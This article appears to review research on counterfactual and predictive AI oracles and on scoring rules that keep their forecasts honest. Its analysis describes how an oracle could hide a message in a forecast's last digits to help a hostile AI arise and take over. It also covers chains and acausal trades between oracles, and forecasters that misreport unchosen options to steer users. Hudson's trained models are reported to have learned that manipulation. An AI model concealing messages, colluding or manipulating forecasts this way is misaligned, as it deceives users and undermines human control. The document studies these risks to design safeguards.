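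The AI makes this sacrifice in the erased world and benefits only in the other one, so, as Dai noted, it must be the kind of agent that pays in a counterfactual mugging. The oracle, by contrast, can follow causal decision theory and care only about its current episode, because it receives its reward within that episode.

Three other conditions must also hold. The AI must emerge early enough to control the outcome before the prediction period ends. The oracle must be able to work out what the AI would require of it, including a design that serves the AI's goals. The message must have the intended effect on the people who read it. The first condition might hold by bad luck, but the other two require an extremely capable oracle.

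If they do hold, sending the message may barely worsen the oracle's score. Armstrong suggests that the oracle could hide it in the less significant digits of a forecast. Changing a probability only after the fourth decimal place adds less than 0.00000001 to the expected squared error. An honest forecast of 20% has an expected squared error of 0.16, which the hostile AI could reduce to zero. The message would then be worth sending if the chance of the AI doing so were above roughly one in 16 million. A program could remove the extra digits by rounding every forecast to two decimal places before anyone sees it, but rounding wouldn't stop an oracle that writes whole articles from hiding a message in the text.

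### How overlapping periods carry the message back

One early arrival of a hostile AI can lead to another. Suppose the hostile AI would emerge in January 2040, each oracle predicts twelve months ahead, people consult a new oracle every six months, and building an AI from a message takes three months.

1. The July 2039 oracle will still be waiting for its grade in January 2040, so the AI can pay it. If people read its message, they have the AI by October 2039.
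2. The January 2039 oracle waits until January 2040. If the draw erases its answer, people will probably still read the July oracle's message, so the AI appears in October and can pay the January oracle. The January oracle therefore sends a message too, which would bring the AI about in April 2039.
3. The July 2038 oracle can expect payment from the AI of April 2039, and so on.

Each step moves the AI's arrival forward by six months, and the twentieth message would bring it about in April 2030. Armstrong calls this a "bucket chain". It continues as long as the time between questions plus the building time is shorter than the prediction period, with enough time left for the AI to take control. Length alone doesn't weaken the chain, because each oracle needs a reward only from the AI that the next oracle's message creates. But if any oracle in the series is reliably honest, and no other oracle's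 prediction period is long enough to cover the gap, earlier oracles have no AI to reward them.

The chain can only speed up the arrival of a hostile AI that was coming anyway. cousin_it saw a further danger for people who rely on oracles to help build a safe AI. The oracles predict a world in which they have been silent, and without their help a hostile AI is more likely to arrive before a safe one. He concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers. Dai thought this was too strong, since such an oracle could still be the best option in some circumstances.

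### Two oracles as a game

Two oracles might produce a hostile AI that would never have existed otherwise. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong sketches how each oracle could include in its answer a design for an AI that gives the other the maximum reward. This would be an "acausal trade", an exchange in which the two sides don't communicate and each relies on predicting the other.

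He later set this out as a game. Oracle 1's answer is erased with probability ε₁, and the oracle can send an honest message *x*₁ or a harmful message *y*₁. For Oracle 2, these are ε₂, *x*₂ and *y*₂. If people read a harmful message from one oracle while the other's answer is erased, they build an AI that controls the grade of the oracle whose answer was erased and rewards it for having sent a harmful message too.

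Let *H* be the reward for an honest answer under normal grading, *D* the lower reward for a harmful answer under normal grading, and *M* the reward that the AI pays. Oracle 1 earns something only when its own answer is erased. If both oracles are honest, its expected reward is ε₁*H*. If both send harmful messages, people read oracle 2's message with probability 1 − ε₂ and build the AI, so oracle 1 expects

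ε₁ × [(1 − ε₂)*M* + ε₂*D*].

The harmful pair pays oracle 1 more than the honest pair when

(1 − ε₂)(*M* − *H*) > ε₂(*H* − *D*).

The same condition applies to oracle 2, with ε₁ in place of ε₂. Each oracle's own erasure rate cancels out of its condition, so a lab that erases more often changes the incentives of the other lab's oracle but not those of its own.

Take *H* = 0.9, *D* = 0, *M* = 1 and an erasure rate of 1% for both, and suppose the AI gives nothing to an oracle that was honest. The left side is 0.099 and the right side 0.009, so the harmful pair pays both. The table gives each oracle's expected reward, given that its own answer is erased, with oracle 1's first:

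| | Oracle 2 honest | Oracle 2 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle 1 honest | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.009, 0 |
| Oracle 1 harmful | 0, 0.009 | 0.99, 0.99 |

The table shows that causal oracles stay honest only while each expects the other to, which is weaker than Armstrong's claim that two causal oracles will not trade with each other. Each oracle does best by matching its partner, whether the partner is honest or sends a harmful message. With these numbers, oracle 1 would switch to the harmful message if it thought oracle 2 had more than a 48% chance of sending one. If the message fits into the last digits of a forecast and lowers its payoff by only 0.0001, so that *D* = 0.8999, a chance of about one in 10,000 is enough.

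A partner can also create that expectation deliberately. Suppose oracle 1 reasons causally, oracle 2 follows functional decision theory, and each knows the other's code. Oracle 2 adopts a policy of always sending *y*₂. Oracle 1 predicts this, treats it as fixed, and compares 0.99 for the harmful message with 0.009 for the honest one. Oracle 2 doesn't have to commit first, as long as oracle 1 can predict that it will follow through. Armstrong considers this closer to trade than to extortion, since both oracles end up with more than honesty would have earned.

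More frequent erasures are only a partial fix. With *D* = 0, the harmful pair no longer does better than the honest pair once the erasure rate reaches 10%. But even at 20%, the expected value for an oracle with a committed partner is still 0.8 from the harmful message and 0.18 from honesty.

A single oracle can also cooperate with itself across episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) describes a button that gives the agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 points in the next. A myopic agent should always press it. But if the agent thinks its predecessor reasoned the same way it does, it compares pressing in every episode, which yields 1 − 10 = −9 points per episode, with never pressing, which yields 0. It therefore doesn't press the button, even though it still cares only about its own episode.

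### Breaking the chain

Armstrong's first remedy for the chain is to reward an oracle only when every other oracle whose answers come out during its prediction period is also erased. The January 2039 oracle then gets no reward if people read the July message. The AI could still reward the July oracle in 2040, so it might arrive three months early, but not ten years early. Independent erasures would almost never coincide, so the oracles again need a shared draw. Someone must also decide which systems count as oracles.

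Even using a single oracle with a single draw may not prevent cooperation. Armstrong points out that an oracle that isn't sure it is alone could design an AI to search for other oracles and reward those that would do the same. A commenter in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* worries that an oracle asked about tomorrow's weather could reason this way. The commenter also worries that the problem may appear early, because it affects oracles that know less. Armstrong thought the chance of success fairly low at first, since the AI would have to be running before the weather arrived.

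cousin_it proposed a cheaper rule for a single operator: after an erasure, stop using oracles until the erased question has its outcome, and buy insurance to compensate clients for the silence. No later message can then pay the erased oracle. How much silence this means depends on how the draws are arranged. With one 90-day question a day and a 1% erasure rate, an erasure comes after about 100 days on average, and oracles are out of use nearly half the time. If one draw covers a whole quarter's questions, operators lose about one quarter in a hundred.

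Very short prediction periods make every version of this cooperation harder. If an oracle predicts ten minutes ahead, a hostile AI would have to emerge, take control and reward the oracle within ten minutes. Armstrong therefore thinks that operators could allow an oracle longer answers if its predictions are short-range. However, most questions people want to ask have outcomes much further in the future.

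A gap in time would protect longer forecasts. If no oracle's prediction period covers 1 January 2035, an AI that appears after that date can't reward any oracle from before it. But everyone would have to observe the gap, including people who could profit by ignoring it. cousin_it pointed out that safety today would then depend on how people behave years from now, because an oracle consulted today will predict whether people will follow the rule. The gap also doesn't protect against a hostile AI that emerges before it.

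Armstrong's remaining proposal for the chain combines a shutdown switch with impatience. The oracle predicts a price for every week of the coming year and earns a reward each week, but values each week's reward at half the previous one. If anyone shuts it down before the year ends, it loses all its rewards. If honest forecasts earn 0.9 a week and perfect ones earn 1, honesty over the whole year is worth about 1.8. An AI that takes over after ten weeks can improve only the remaining weeks, which adds about 0.0002. The oracle therefore expects to lose from the deal if the chance of shutdown is above one in 9,000.

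This calculation assumes that the AI can't give more than 1 a week or rewrite the first ten weeks' scores, and that the switch works during a takeover. Armstrong suspects that a shutdown system may be easier to defend against an AI that attacks from outside than against the AI it is meant to control.

### A decision rule that refuses every deal

For the two-oracle game, Armstrong designed a decision rule that mixes the functional and causal approaches. It works in two steps:

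1. The oracle assumes that its decision procedure outputs some fixed default, such as a blank message, and works out what every other agent would do if they expected that.
2. It holds their behaviour fixed and chooses whichever answer would then cause it the highest reward.

In the game, a blank message from oracle 1 would never lead anyone to build an AI, so oracle 2 has no reason to send *y*₂ and answers honestly. Oracle 1 takes oracle 2's honesty as given, so its best reply is *x*₁. The harmful pair arises only if each oracle's choice depends on the other's, and the first step removes that dependence.

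A partner can defeat the rule by pretending that it has no choice. If oracle 2 would send *y*₂ even in response to a blank message, the second step leads oracle 1 to send *y*₁. Oracle 2 therefore gains by appearing to always send *y*₂. Armstrong replies that oracle 1 must notice that oracle 2 gains nothing by sending *y*₂ to a partner that sends only a blank message. It must also consider whether some earlier system built oracle 2 to send *y*₂ regardless and, if so, what that system would have done. These requirements are demanding for a rule meant to keep the oracle simple. The rule does have the advantage over functional decision theory that it doesn't have to tell extortion from honest trade, because it treats both as if they weren't happening.

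The rule also makes forecasts less accurate when oracles influence one another. Suppose company 20 now has two labs whose investors, after one lab's erasure, read the other lab's forecast. Oracle 1's default forecast is 0, so it assumes that oracle 2 will respond with 4.2 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.2, and it predicts 4.2 + 0.6 × 4.2 = 6.72. If oracle 2 anticipates this, it answers 8.23 instead, and the profit after oracle 1's erasure is 9.14. (These figures ignore the rare double erasures.) Armstrong accepts such errors so that the oracles refuse all deals.

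Even an agent that cares only about "its own answer" may cooperate for selfish reasons if it doesn't know which player it is. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives a game in which mutual cooperation earns 1 each, while a lone defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1. If the players' moves have an even chance of being swapped, defecting against a cooperator earns only 0.5 on average, so cooperating is better. Armstrong would therefore tell the oracle exactly which box it is in, at what time, and which question it is answering.

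The commenter Ofer doubted this could work for a trained model. A distant superintelligence might run many simulations of the oracle, give each the same description of its box, and reward the answers it wanted. Armstrong suggested making the oracle assign zero probability to being in such a simulation. Ofer replied that this assumes engineers can choose what the oracle believes before they train it.

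The rule also may not last. An agent that follows it does badly in many situations where others predict its behaviour, so it would want to build a successor without the rule. *Open Problems with Myopia* cites Armstrong's work as one route to a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would reject deals and never replace itself with something cleverer. An agent using causal decision theory would want to replace itself for the same reason as one following Armstrong's rule. One commenter guessed that giving an AI a dumb decision theory would be about as hard as aligning it.

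### Oracles that only simulate

None of these remedies would help if the harmful pair could arise without any bargaining. A commenter named Hobson gives an example in *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*. Two oracles, one predicting share prices and the other crop yields, each simulate the world as it would be without themselves and report what they find. Neither tries to maximise anything.

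Suppose both lists of numbers encode the same hostile AI. In the share-price oracle's simulation, people read the crop forecast, and the AI encoded in it escapes and manipulates the market until the prices encode it too, so the share-price oracle reports those prices. The crop oracle's simulation runs the same way with the roles reversed. Each oracle has correctly predicted what would happen if it had stayed silent. Hobson concludes that neither myopia nor causal reasoning can solve this.

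The example shows that a harmful pair of answers can be self-confirming, but not that the oracles would arrive at it. An ordinary pair of forecasts can also be self-confirming, and if two oracles started from ordinary forecasts and adjusted to each other, there is no obvious way they would reach numbers that encode an AI.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a more likely path, which needs only one predictor. If people ask for a future article that a hostile AI is likely to have written, an accurate prediction is a copy of the AI's work. Unusual requests can make this worse. A complete solution to AI alignment appearing today would be so improbable that a hidden superintelligence may be the best explanation for it. The paper argues that without a remedy, such a predictor doesn't reduce overall risk, because it gives safe answers mainly when the future was going to be safe anyway.

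Hobson's remedy is for each oracle to simulate a world in which its own algorithm outputs "Null". Inside the simulation, the oracle searches for every process that computes its answer, including other oracles' models of it, and blanks the result. Hobson compares this to a simulated world in which the millionth digit of pi always comes out as 7, even in maths books. With oracle 1 blanked out, oracle 2 has no other oracle to cooperate with, and Hobson argues that the same step makes any number of oracles safe.

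For company 20, the procedure stops the two labs' oracles from pushing each other's forecasts towards 10.5. Oracle 1 simulates a world in which it outputs nothing. In that world, oracle 2 runs its own simulation in which it is silent too, so it predicts 6. Investors in oracle 1's simulation read that forecast, and oracle 1 reports a profit of 7.8. But this works only if oracle 2 follows the same procedure. It also requires a test for whether a process in a rival's computer counts as "the same computation", which Hobson admits may be hard to define formally.

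### Would a trained predictor reason this way?

Someone who accepts all the algebra can still raise Christiano's objection that incentives don't determine what training selects. In an oracle's training record, no hostile AI has rewarded a message, while the honest grader penalises every harmful message it scores, even if only slightly. Rubi and Johannes hope that oracles will reason causally by default, since the recorded outcomes are the same whatever the oracle predicts, but an oracle that reasons acausally could have the same training record.

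Language models already use this kind of reasoning when someone describes the situation to them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same type of game as the one with the two rooms. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar its partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often on causal grounds.

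Kundu and colleagues also model partial similarity as *b*, the chance that the partner makes the same switch as the player. When their model is applied to the two oracles, an honest pair stays honest unless *b* is above 0.91. If an oracle loses only 0.0001 by sending the harmful message, the threshold falls to about 0.001. These thresholds are not predictions about real systems. The models in the experiment read an explicit description of a game and a similarity score, and some cooperated even when the score came from random coin tosses. An oracle would have to notice the game unprompted, identify its partner and find a message that works.

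Training can also push models toward causal decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself. The trainers scored each sampled answer by its average result against the others in its group. If a share *c* of the group cooperates, a cooperator scores 2*c* − 1 and a defector 2*c*, so defectors always score higher and training reinforces defection. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. Without such training, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 answers.

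A model's stated preference in philosophy may have little to do with how it forecasts wheat prices. If the preference does affect its forecasts, operators who build an oracle from a general-purpose language model can't assume that it reasons causally, though they may be able to train it to. Causal reasoning would make two such oracles less likely to start a trade, but it wouldn't protect either of them from a partner that had committed itself, or from cousin_it's chain, in which only the hostile AI has to reason non-causally.

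## Answers that remain correct after people act on them

Erasure gives a counterfactual oracle an incentive to answer honestly, but the oracle's answers describe what would happen if nobody read them. Three other proposals let people read every answer and are designed to produce answers that remain correct after readers act on them.

### A forecast for every policy

Boeken and colleagues use a simplified epidemic to show how a forecaster can avoid a self-defeating prediction. A government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. If the forecaster announces 80%, the government acts and few people fall ill, but if it announces 30%, the government does nothing and many people are infected. No forecast from 0 to 100% is correct, and the 1954 proofs don't apply, because the government's reaction jumps at 50%.

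The difficulty disappears if the forecaster predicts infections both with and without distancing. It gives a 100% chance of many infections without distancing and a 0% chance with distancing. The government reads both predictions and chooses distancing, and infections stay low, as predicted. A set of predictions like this, one for each action people might take, is a conditional forecast. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes conditional forecasts when it projects global temperatures under several pollution scenarios. A counterfactual oracle supplies roughly one prediction in such a set, the one for what happens if people carry on without a forecast.

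For this to work, the forecast *F* may affect the outcome *Y* only by affecting the action *A*. Once the action is fixed, the outcome must have the same probabilities whatever the forecaster said:

P(*Y* | *A*, *F*) = P(*Y* | *A*) for every *F*.

Boeken and colleagues call this forecast invariance. It resembles the no-influence condition, but it accounts for people's reactions by listing them, whereas erasure prevents them. The researchers also prove a converse. If some path of influence from the forecast to the outcome bypasses the listed actions, someone who knows which things affect which, but not how, cannot be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists.

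Households also read forecasts, and their reactions can invalidate one that is conditioned only on government policy. If "100% without distancing" frightens people into staying at home, infections will stay low even if the government does nothing, making the forecast false. The forecaster can fix this by also conditioning on how cautious households are, but each combination of policy and reaction needs its own forecast. Two policies and three levels of caution require six forecasts, while twenty yes-or-no reactions would require more than a million.

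The forecaster must also predict what a policy causes, which can differ from what usually accompanies it. Suppose severe waves of a disease infect 40% of a town without distancing and 20% with it, while mild waves infect 10% without it and 5% with it. If past governments imposed distancing only in severe waves, the records show 20% infected with distancing and 10% without. A forecaster that copied the records would make distancing look harmful. Boeken and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no other factor influences both the action and the outcome.

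### Lying about the option nobody takes

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the forecaster may score better by giving a false one. Its grade depends only on what happened after the action people took, not on what would have happened after the others. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how a forecaster can exploit this. In Boeken and colleagues' version, option A succeeds 50% of the time and option B 25%, and the user takes whichever looks better. The forecaster's score is minus the squared error.

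| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Option taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | −0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | −0.19 |

The forecaster gains by understating the chance that A, the better option, will succeed. Its forecast for B is honest and the grader confirms it, while nobody ever tests the false forecast for A. The scoring rewards predictable outcomes, and a probable failure is easier to predict than a coin toss. If A succeeded 95% of the time, the forecaster would score best by being honest. But an honest forecast also scores better for a plan that fails 99% of the time than for one that works 60% of the time, with expected squared errors of about 0.01 and 0.24.

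Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule prevents this when a single forecaster advises a user who always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to tell the grader which ones are desirable.

Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility theorem, which allows users to react to forecasts in any way at all. Under some reactions, the forecaster misreports even the option that the user takes. Imagine a company that launches a risky new product only if the forecast chance of success is at least 20%, and otherwise keeps an old product with a 50% chance of meeting its sales target. The new product's true chance is 10%. If the forecaster says so, the company keeps the old product and the expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster says 20%, the company launches, and the expected score is

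−(0.2 − 0.1)² − 0.1 × 0.9 = −0.10.

The forecaster has doubled the true figure even though the grader observes the launch. By the theorem, an ordinary scoring rule, which uses only the forecast for the action taken and the outcome, fails for some reaction of this kind even when forecast invariance holds. The theorem requires only that a slightly false forecast of an easy event can outscore an honest forecast of a hard one, which is true of squared error. Randomising doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem also covers users who give every action some chance. Any guarantee must therefore restrict how users react or let the grader use more than that one forecast and the outcome.

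These results concern a forecaster that takes its influence on the choice into account. Ordinary training on past decisions doesn't reward that. Boeken and colleagues show that if every action occurs in the records and forecast invariance holds, fitting the conditional forecasts once makes them correct, and retraining doesn't change them. In the market of 26 companies, by contrast, an oracle that learned from published forecasts would have to keep revising them. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists several ways a trained system might exploit its influence anyway. For example, it might search for the prediction with the best expected score, or carry habits learned from historical data into a setting where its predictions affect the outcome. Competition between developers could also favour systems that exploit their influence.

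### Paying for good results, or for accuracy alone

One of the two repairs that Boeken and colleagues offer is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the user. The user assigns each result a value *U* between 0 and 1 and takes the action with the highest expected value according to the forecast. A forecaster paid *U* has no reason to run down the best option, since its interests match the user's. But any forecast that leads to the same action earns the same pay, so the numbers themselves can be wrong. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for accuracy:

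score = *U* + Δ × *S*′,

where *S*′ is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1 for the action taken, and Δ is smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions.

In the example with options A and B, let success be worth 1 and failure 0. The options' expected values differ by 0.25, so Δ can be 0.2, and *S*′ can be 1 minus the squared error. An honest answer now has an expected score of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, compared with 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.41 for steering the user to B.

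The limit on Δ matters when options are close in value. Suppose one option is certain to yield 0.50, and another has a 52% chance of yielding 1 and otherwise yields 0. With Δ = 0.2, the forecaster would earn 0.70 from the certain option and 0.67 from the gamble, so it would steer the user away from the better choice. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a single expert who recommends an action to a client and predicts its result. Apart from special cases, payments can make the expert honest only about which action is best and what its average value is. Boeken and colleagues get a full forecast for the chosen action only because they assume the client knows the size of the gap in advance.

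This repair loses much of what made oracles attractive. The user has to put a value on every outcome, and the oracle gets a higher score by raising the recorded value, whether or not people are better off. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that outcomes can change what people value, or how honestly they can report it.

The other repair leaves values out and removes the reward for predictability directly. If several outcomes follow from the same forecast, the grader can estimate the variance, which is what tempts the forecaster to steer, and subtract it. For one action with *n* outcomes, a forecast *f* and an observed success rate *r*, the penalty is

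(*r* − *f*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1).

Suppose the forecast is that 30% of the clinics adopting a hygiene policy will have an outbreak. Ten clinics adopt it and four have outbreaks, so the penalty is 0.01 − 0.24/9, or about −0.017. The penalty can fall below zero by chance, but with at least two outcomes, its average equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. An honest forecaster therefore expects a penalty of zero whichever action people take, and gains nothing by steering them toward an action with more predictable outcomes.

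This method doesn't need forecast invariance, only a correct forecast to aim for. In the earlier example of the newspaper and the bank, the three self-confirming forecasts would have an average penalty of zero, and announcing that a run is certain would no longer score better. The forecaster no longer gains from panic, but it has no reason to prefer the forecast that leaves the bank standing. It also isn't penalized for lying about actions that nobody takes. Finally, the method needs repetition, which is possible when many clinics act on one forecast but not when the forecast is about a single election.

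In 2011, Chen and colleagues proposed an older remedy, which is to choose the action partly at random and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. The forecaster's expected score is then the sum of its expected scores on all the actions, whatever their probabilities. With options A and B, honest forecasts have an expected score of −0.4375, and the false 20% forecast for A lowers it by 0.09. But the user must give every action some chance, including disastrous ones, and must then carry out whichever action is drawn. *Joint Scoring Rules* objects that people often can't commit to that. Making the chances tiny doesn't help with training, because it would take an enormous number of examples for the rare actions to appear at all.

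### Two forecasters with opposite interests

*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, gets rid of the variance by adding a second forecaster. Each forecaster makes a full conditional forecast, people act, and the grader pays each one the difference between its own score and the average score of its rivals:

*S*ᵢ = *s*(*p*ᵢ, *y*) − average of *s*(*p*ⱼ, *y*) over the other forecasters *j*.

Here *s* is any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, *y* is the outcome, and *p*ᵢ is forecaster *i*'s prediction for the action that people took. The payments always add up to zero. With two forecasters, squared error and a true probability *q*, the first forecaster's expected payment is

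[−(*p*₁ − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*)] − [−(*p*₂ − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p*₂ − *q*)² − (*p*₁ − *q*)².

The variance *q*(1 − *q*) cancels. A more predictable world would raise both scores equally, and a less predictable one would lower both equally, so the rewards would not change. The correction by Boeken and colleagues subtracts the same term but needs at least two outcomes to estimate it, whereas using a rival forecast requires only one.

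In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a single number, the best-scoring answer is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the care. The expected score is then −0.13, while an answer of 71% would trigger the care and score −0.42. Asking one forecaster for conditional forecasts, one with extra care and one without, doesn't fix this. Honest forecasts lead to extra care and an expected score of −0.16, while falsely claiming that care would raise the risk to 95% leads to no extra care and a score of −0.09.

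Suppose two forecasters now compete. Both correctly estimate the risk without care at 90%, and when they disagree about an option, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast.

| Forecaster 1's risk with care | Forecaster 2's risk with care | Hospital's choice | Payment to 1 | Payment to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Care | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 95% | No care | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 95% | Care | +0.56 | −0.56 |

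When both forecasters lie, either can gain 0.56 by telling the truth, so the shared lie isn't stable. This holds only because the hospital believes the more favourable forecast. If it believed the less favourable one, one forecaster could block the care with a lie that nobody would ever test, and the other couldn't expose it.

Hudson proves the general result for equilibria, in which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the user takes the action they would have chosen with full information, and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that the only symmetric rules that can achieve this are zero-sum rules of this form, so developers are unlikely to create the incentive by accident.

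Forecasts for the other actions can be wrong, but competition limits the errors on options that are nearly as good as the best. For example, a second treatment might leave the patient with a 25% risk. If one forecaster misstated that figure by more than about 5 points, its rival could claim a risk just under 20%, get the hospital to use the second treatment, and win with the smaller error. A user who also randomises among the actions they find acceptable gets honest forecasts for all of them, without risking a catastrophic action.

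If the listed actions are vague, a forecaster can again influence what the user does. Hudson gives the example of someone who compares restaurants without saying what they would order. A forecaster could push them towards the cheap dish by predicting that they won't enjoy their meal. The remedy is to list many detailed options, which the user can search by halves. They ask what would happen if they chose from each half, keep the better half and repeat, so 1,024 options take ten comparisons. A quicker method is to ask a forecaster first, under a separate score, which option the user will end up taking. The user then needs only one comparison, between that option and all the others together.

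### Testing the competition in a toy world

Hudson's experiments in *Joint Scoring Rules* use a world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables that describe the situation. A randomly generated neural network fixes the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences chooses an action at random, but is more likely to pick one that looks better given the forecasts. Hudson deliberately made manipulation easy to learn by including in the training calculation each forecast's effect on the user's choice, which ordinary training ignores.

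Hudson trained one group of models only on their own accuracy. These models became the most accurate about the actions the user took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. When it fell, the user's results stopped improving. The models had learned to make unfamiliar actions look bad, which kept the user from trying them, and the less a model knew about an action, the stronger the pressure to do this became. Models trained on the zero-sum score kept improving on both measures of accuracy, and the user's results kept improving too. It made little difference whether a model competed against an identical copy or a slightly different version made by randomly switching off parts of the network.

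In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the user's choice from the training calculation. Competition between slightly different versions removed the manipulation faster and more completely. Hudson suspects that small disagreements give the more accurate version a reason to get a neglected action chosen.

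The simulated user had some chance of choosing every action, which is an easier case than the main theorem's, where the user always takes the action that looks best. Hudson found no major change when the user chose only among actions of above-average value. The experiments show that the zero-sum score works when a system is optimising its influence on the user, but they give little evidence about whether a large model would discover that influence by itself.

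### What the rivals must have in common

The proof in *Joint Scoring Rules* assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more than another, it can raise its score by steering the decision towards the option its rival predicts least accurately. Suppose a patient's risk is 20% with extra care and 90% without it, and forecaster 2, who knows nothing about the patient, answers 50% to everything. The hospital gives extra care only when the most favourable forecasts suggest that it lowers the risk. If forecaster 1 is honest, the patient gets the care, and forecaster 1 scores (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. If forecaster 1 says that care would raise the risk to 95%, the most favourable forecast is 50% with or without care, so the hospital withholds it and forecaster 1's score rises to (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16.

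Two copies of one model would have the same knowledge, but they may also reason alike. A copy that follows causal decision theory tries to beat its rival. One that follows functional decision theory expects to tie and score zero whatever it says, so its score gives it no reason either to lie or to be honest. Any outside reward, such as one from a future AI, would then determine whether it is honest. The same is true of two forecasters that openly collude, because their scores add up to zero whether they both tell the truth or agree on a lie.

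Some cooperation is useful, however. A hospital may find it hard to ignore every unfavourable forecast and may prefer to average them. With two forecasters, averaging works for users whose preferences satisfy a mild consistency condition. With three, a lie can persist because no forecaster can correct the decision alone. For example, suppose a patient has a 40% risk of death without extra care and 20% with it, and all three forecasters report the 40% correctly but say that care means certain death. One forecaster acting alone can at most claim 0% with care and 100% without, which brings the averages to 67% and 60%, so the hospital still withholds the care. If two do this together, the averages are 33% and 80%, so the hospital gives the care and both forecasters gain points. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that averaging works for any number of forecasters if groups can coordinate in this way.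 The design therefore benefits when forecasters cooperate to win points from a liar, but a pair that has agreed not to compete provides no protection.

### A range fixed by a rule

Conditional forecasts depend on someone's list of actions. Heitzig instead keeps the plain question "how likely is this?" and accepts that more than one answer may be correct once announced. In the startup example, the oracle would be correct if it announced a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success, and the chance is 40% if it declines to answer. The 80% answer is unstable, like the 60% forecast of a bank run, so repeatedly updating a forecast that starts near 80% would lead to 10% or 90%.

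Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that people lay down in advance. The set should obviously contain the true chance as it stands after people have read the set, but this requirement alone isn't enough. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet it, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The range from 0 to 100% always meets it too, but is useless.

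The stronger requirement allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Someone who reads "10% to 40%" may act as though the oracle had said 30%, or may ignore it. For any part *C*′ of the reported set *C*, let *f*(*C*′) be the chance of success if people act on *C*′, where the empty set stands for no answer at all. Heitzig calls *C* strongly self-consistent if

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* }.

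The set then contains exactly the chances that the possible readings of the answer would bring about. Enlarging the set allows more readings, so it can add chances but not remove any. Because of this property, the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest self-consistent set exists, and the oracle reports that one. If the answer doesn't affect the outcome, this set contains only the ordinary forecast.

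The result is easiest to follow if the answer must be an unbroken range. People may ignore the answer, which leaves the chance of success at 40%, so the range must include 40%. Someone may also act on 40%, which in Heitzig's reaction curve leads to a 31% chance of success, so the range must include 31% too. Repeating this step adds 23%, 17%, 14% and so on, falling towards 10%. The range must therefore stretch from 10% to 40%. It needn't go further, because acting on any value inside it leads to a chance between 10% and 31%.

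Heitzig proves that this pattern holds generally under two conditions. The outcome must rise continuously with the announced number, or at least never fall, and the reaction to an announced range must stay within the reactions to the single numbers in it. The answer is then a range from the baseline to the self-confirming value that someone would reach by starting at the baseline and asking repeatedly. For company 20 in the invented market, the range would run from 6, the counterfactual oracle's forecast, to 10.5, the self-confirming forecast.

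Heitzig's full example breaks the second condition. It adds an ambiguity term, which represents a founder unsettled by a vague answer:

*f*(*C*) = (1 − 0.6*w*) *g*(*m*) + 0.6*w* × 0.4,

where *m* is the midpoint of the set, *w* is its width and *g* is the reaction to a single number. The wider the answer, the more the outcome drifts back towards 40%. If the set needn't be unbroken, the smallest one is now a solid block from 10% to about 26%, with isolated points scattered up to 40%, which would be awkward to report. Setting the 0.6 to zero removes the term and satisfies both conditions, and the theorem gives 10% to 40% for the unbroken range. In this case the range would be the same with the term left in, because it only mixes values between 10% and 31% with the baseline.

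### What a wide answer costs

An investor who can put $1 million into the startup and would receive $4 million if it succeeds should invest if the chance of success is above 25%. A range from 10% to 40% doesn't settle whether to invest. The investor has to add a rule for dealing with ranges, and choosing that rule gives the investor some of the discretion that Heitzig took away from the oracle.

The range also leaves out the two hopeful answers, since nobody who starts from the baseline of 40% would reach them. Heitzig describes a more even-handed version that must include the baseline and every self-confirming value. In the startup example, it runs from 10% to 90%. People must choose between the versions in advance, and their choice can affect the startup a good deal. If the ambiguity term is left out and people act on the midpoint of the range they read, the narrow range leads to an 18%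 chance of success and the wide one to 42%, compared with 40% if the oracle says nothing. The narrow range gives the founder more information but does her more harm. Heitzig's rule is meant to stop the oracle from choosing that harm, but not to prevent the harm itself.

The answer can also depend heavily on the baseline, which is an estimate of what would happen without an answer. A baseline of 79% gives a range from 10% to 79%, while 81% gives a range from 81% to 90%. A two-point error in the baseline could therefore turn an encouraging answer into a range so wide that it is almost uninformative.

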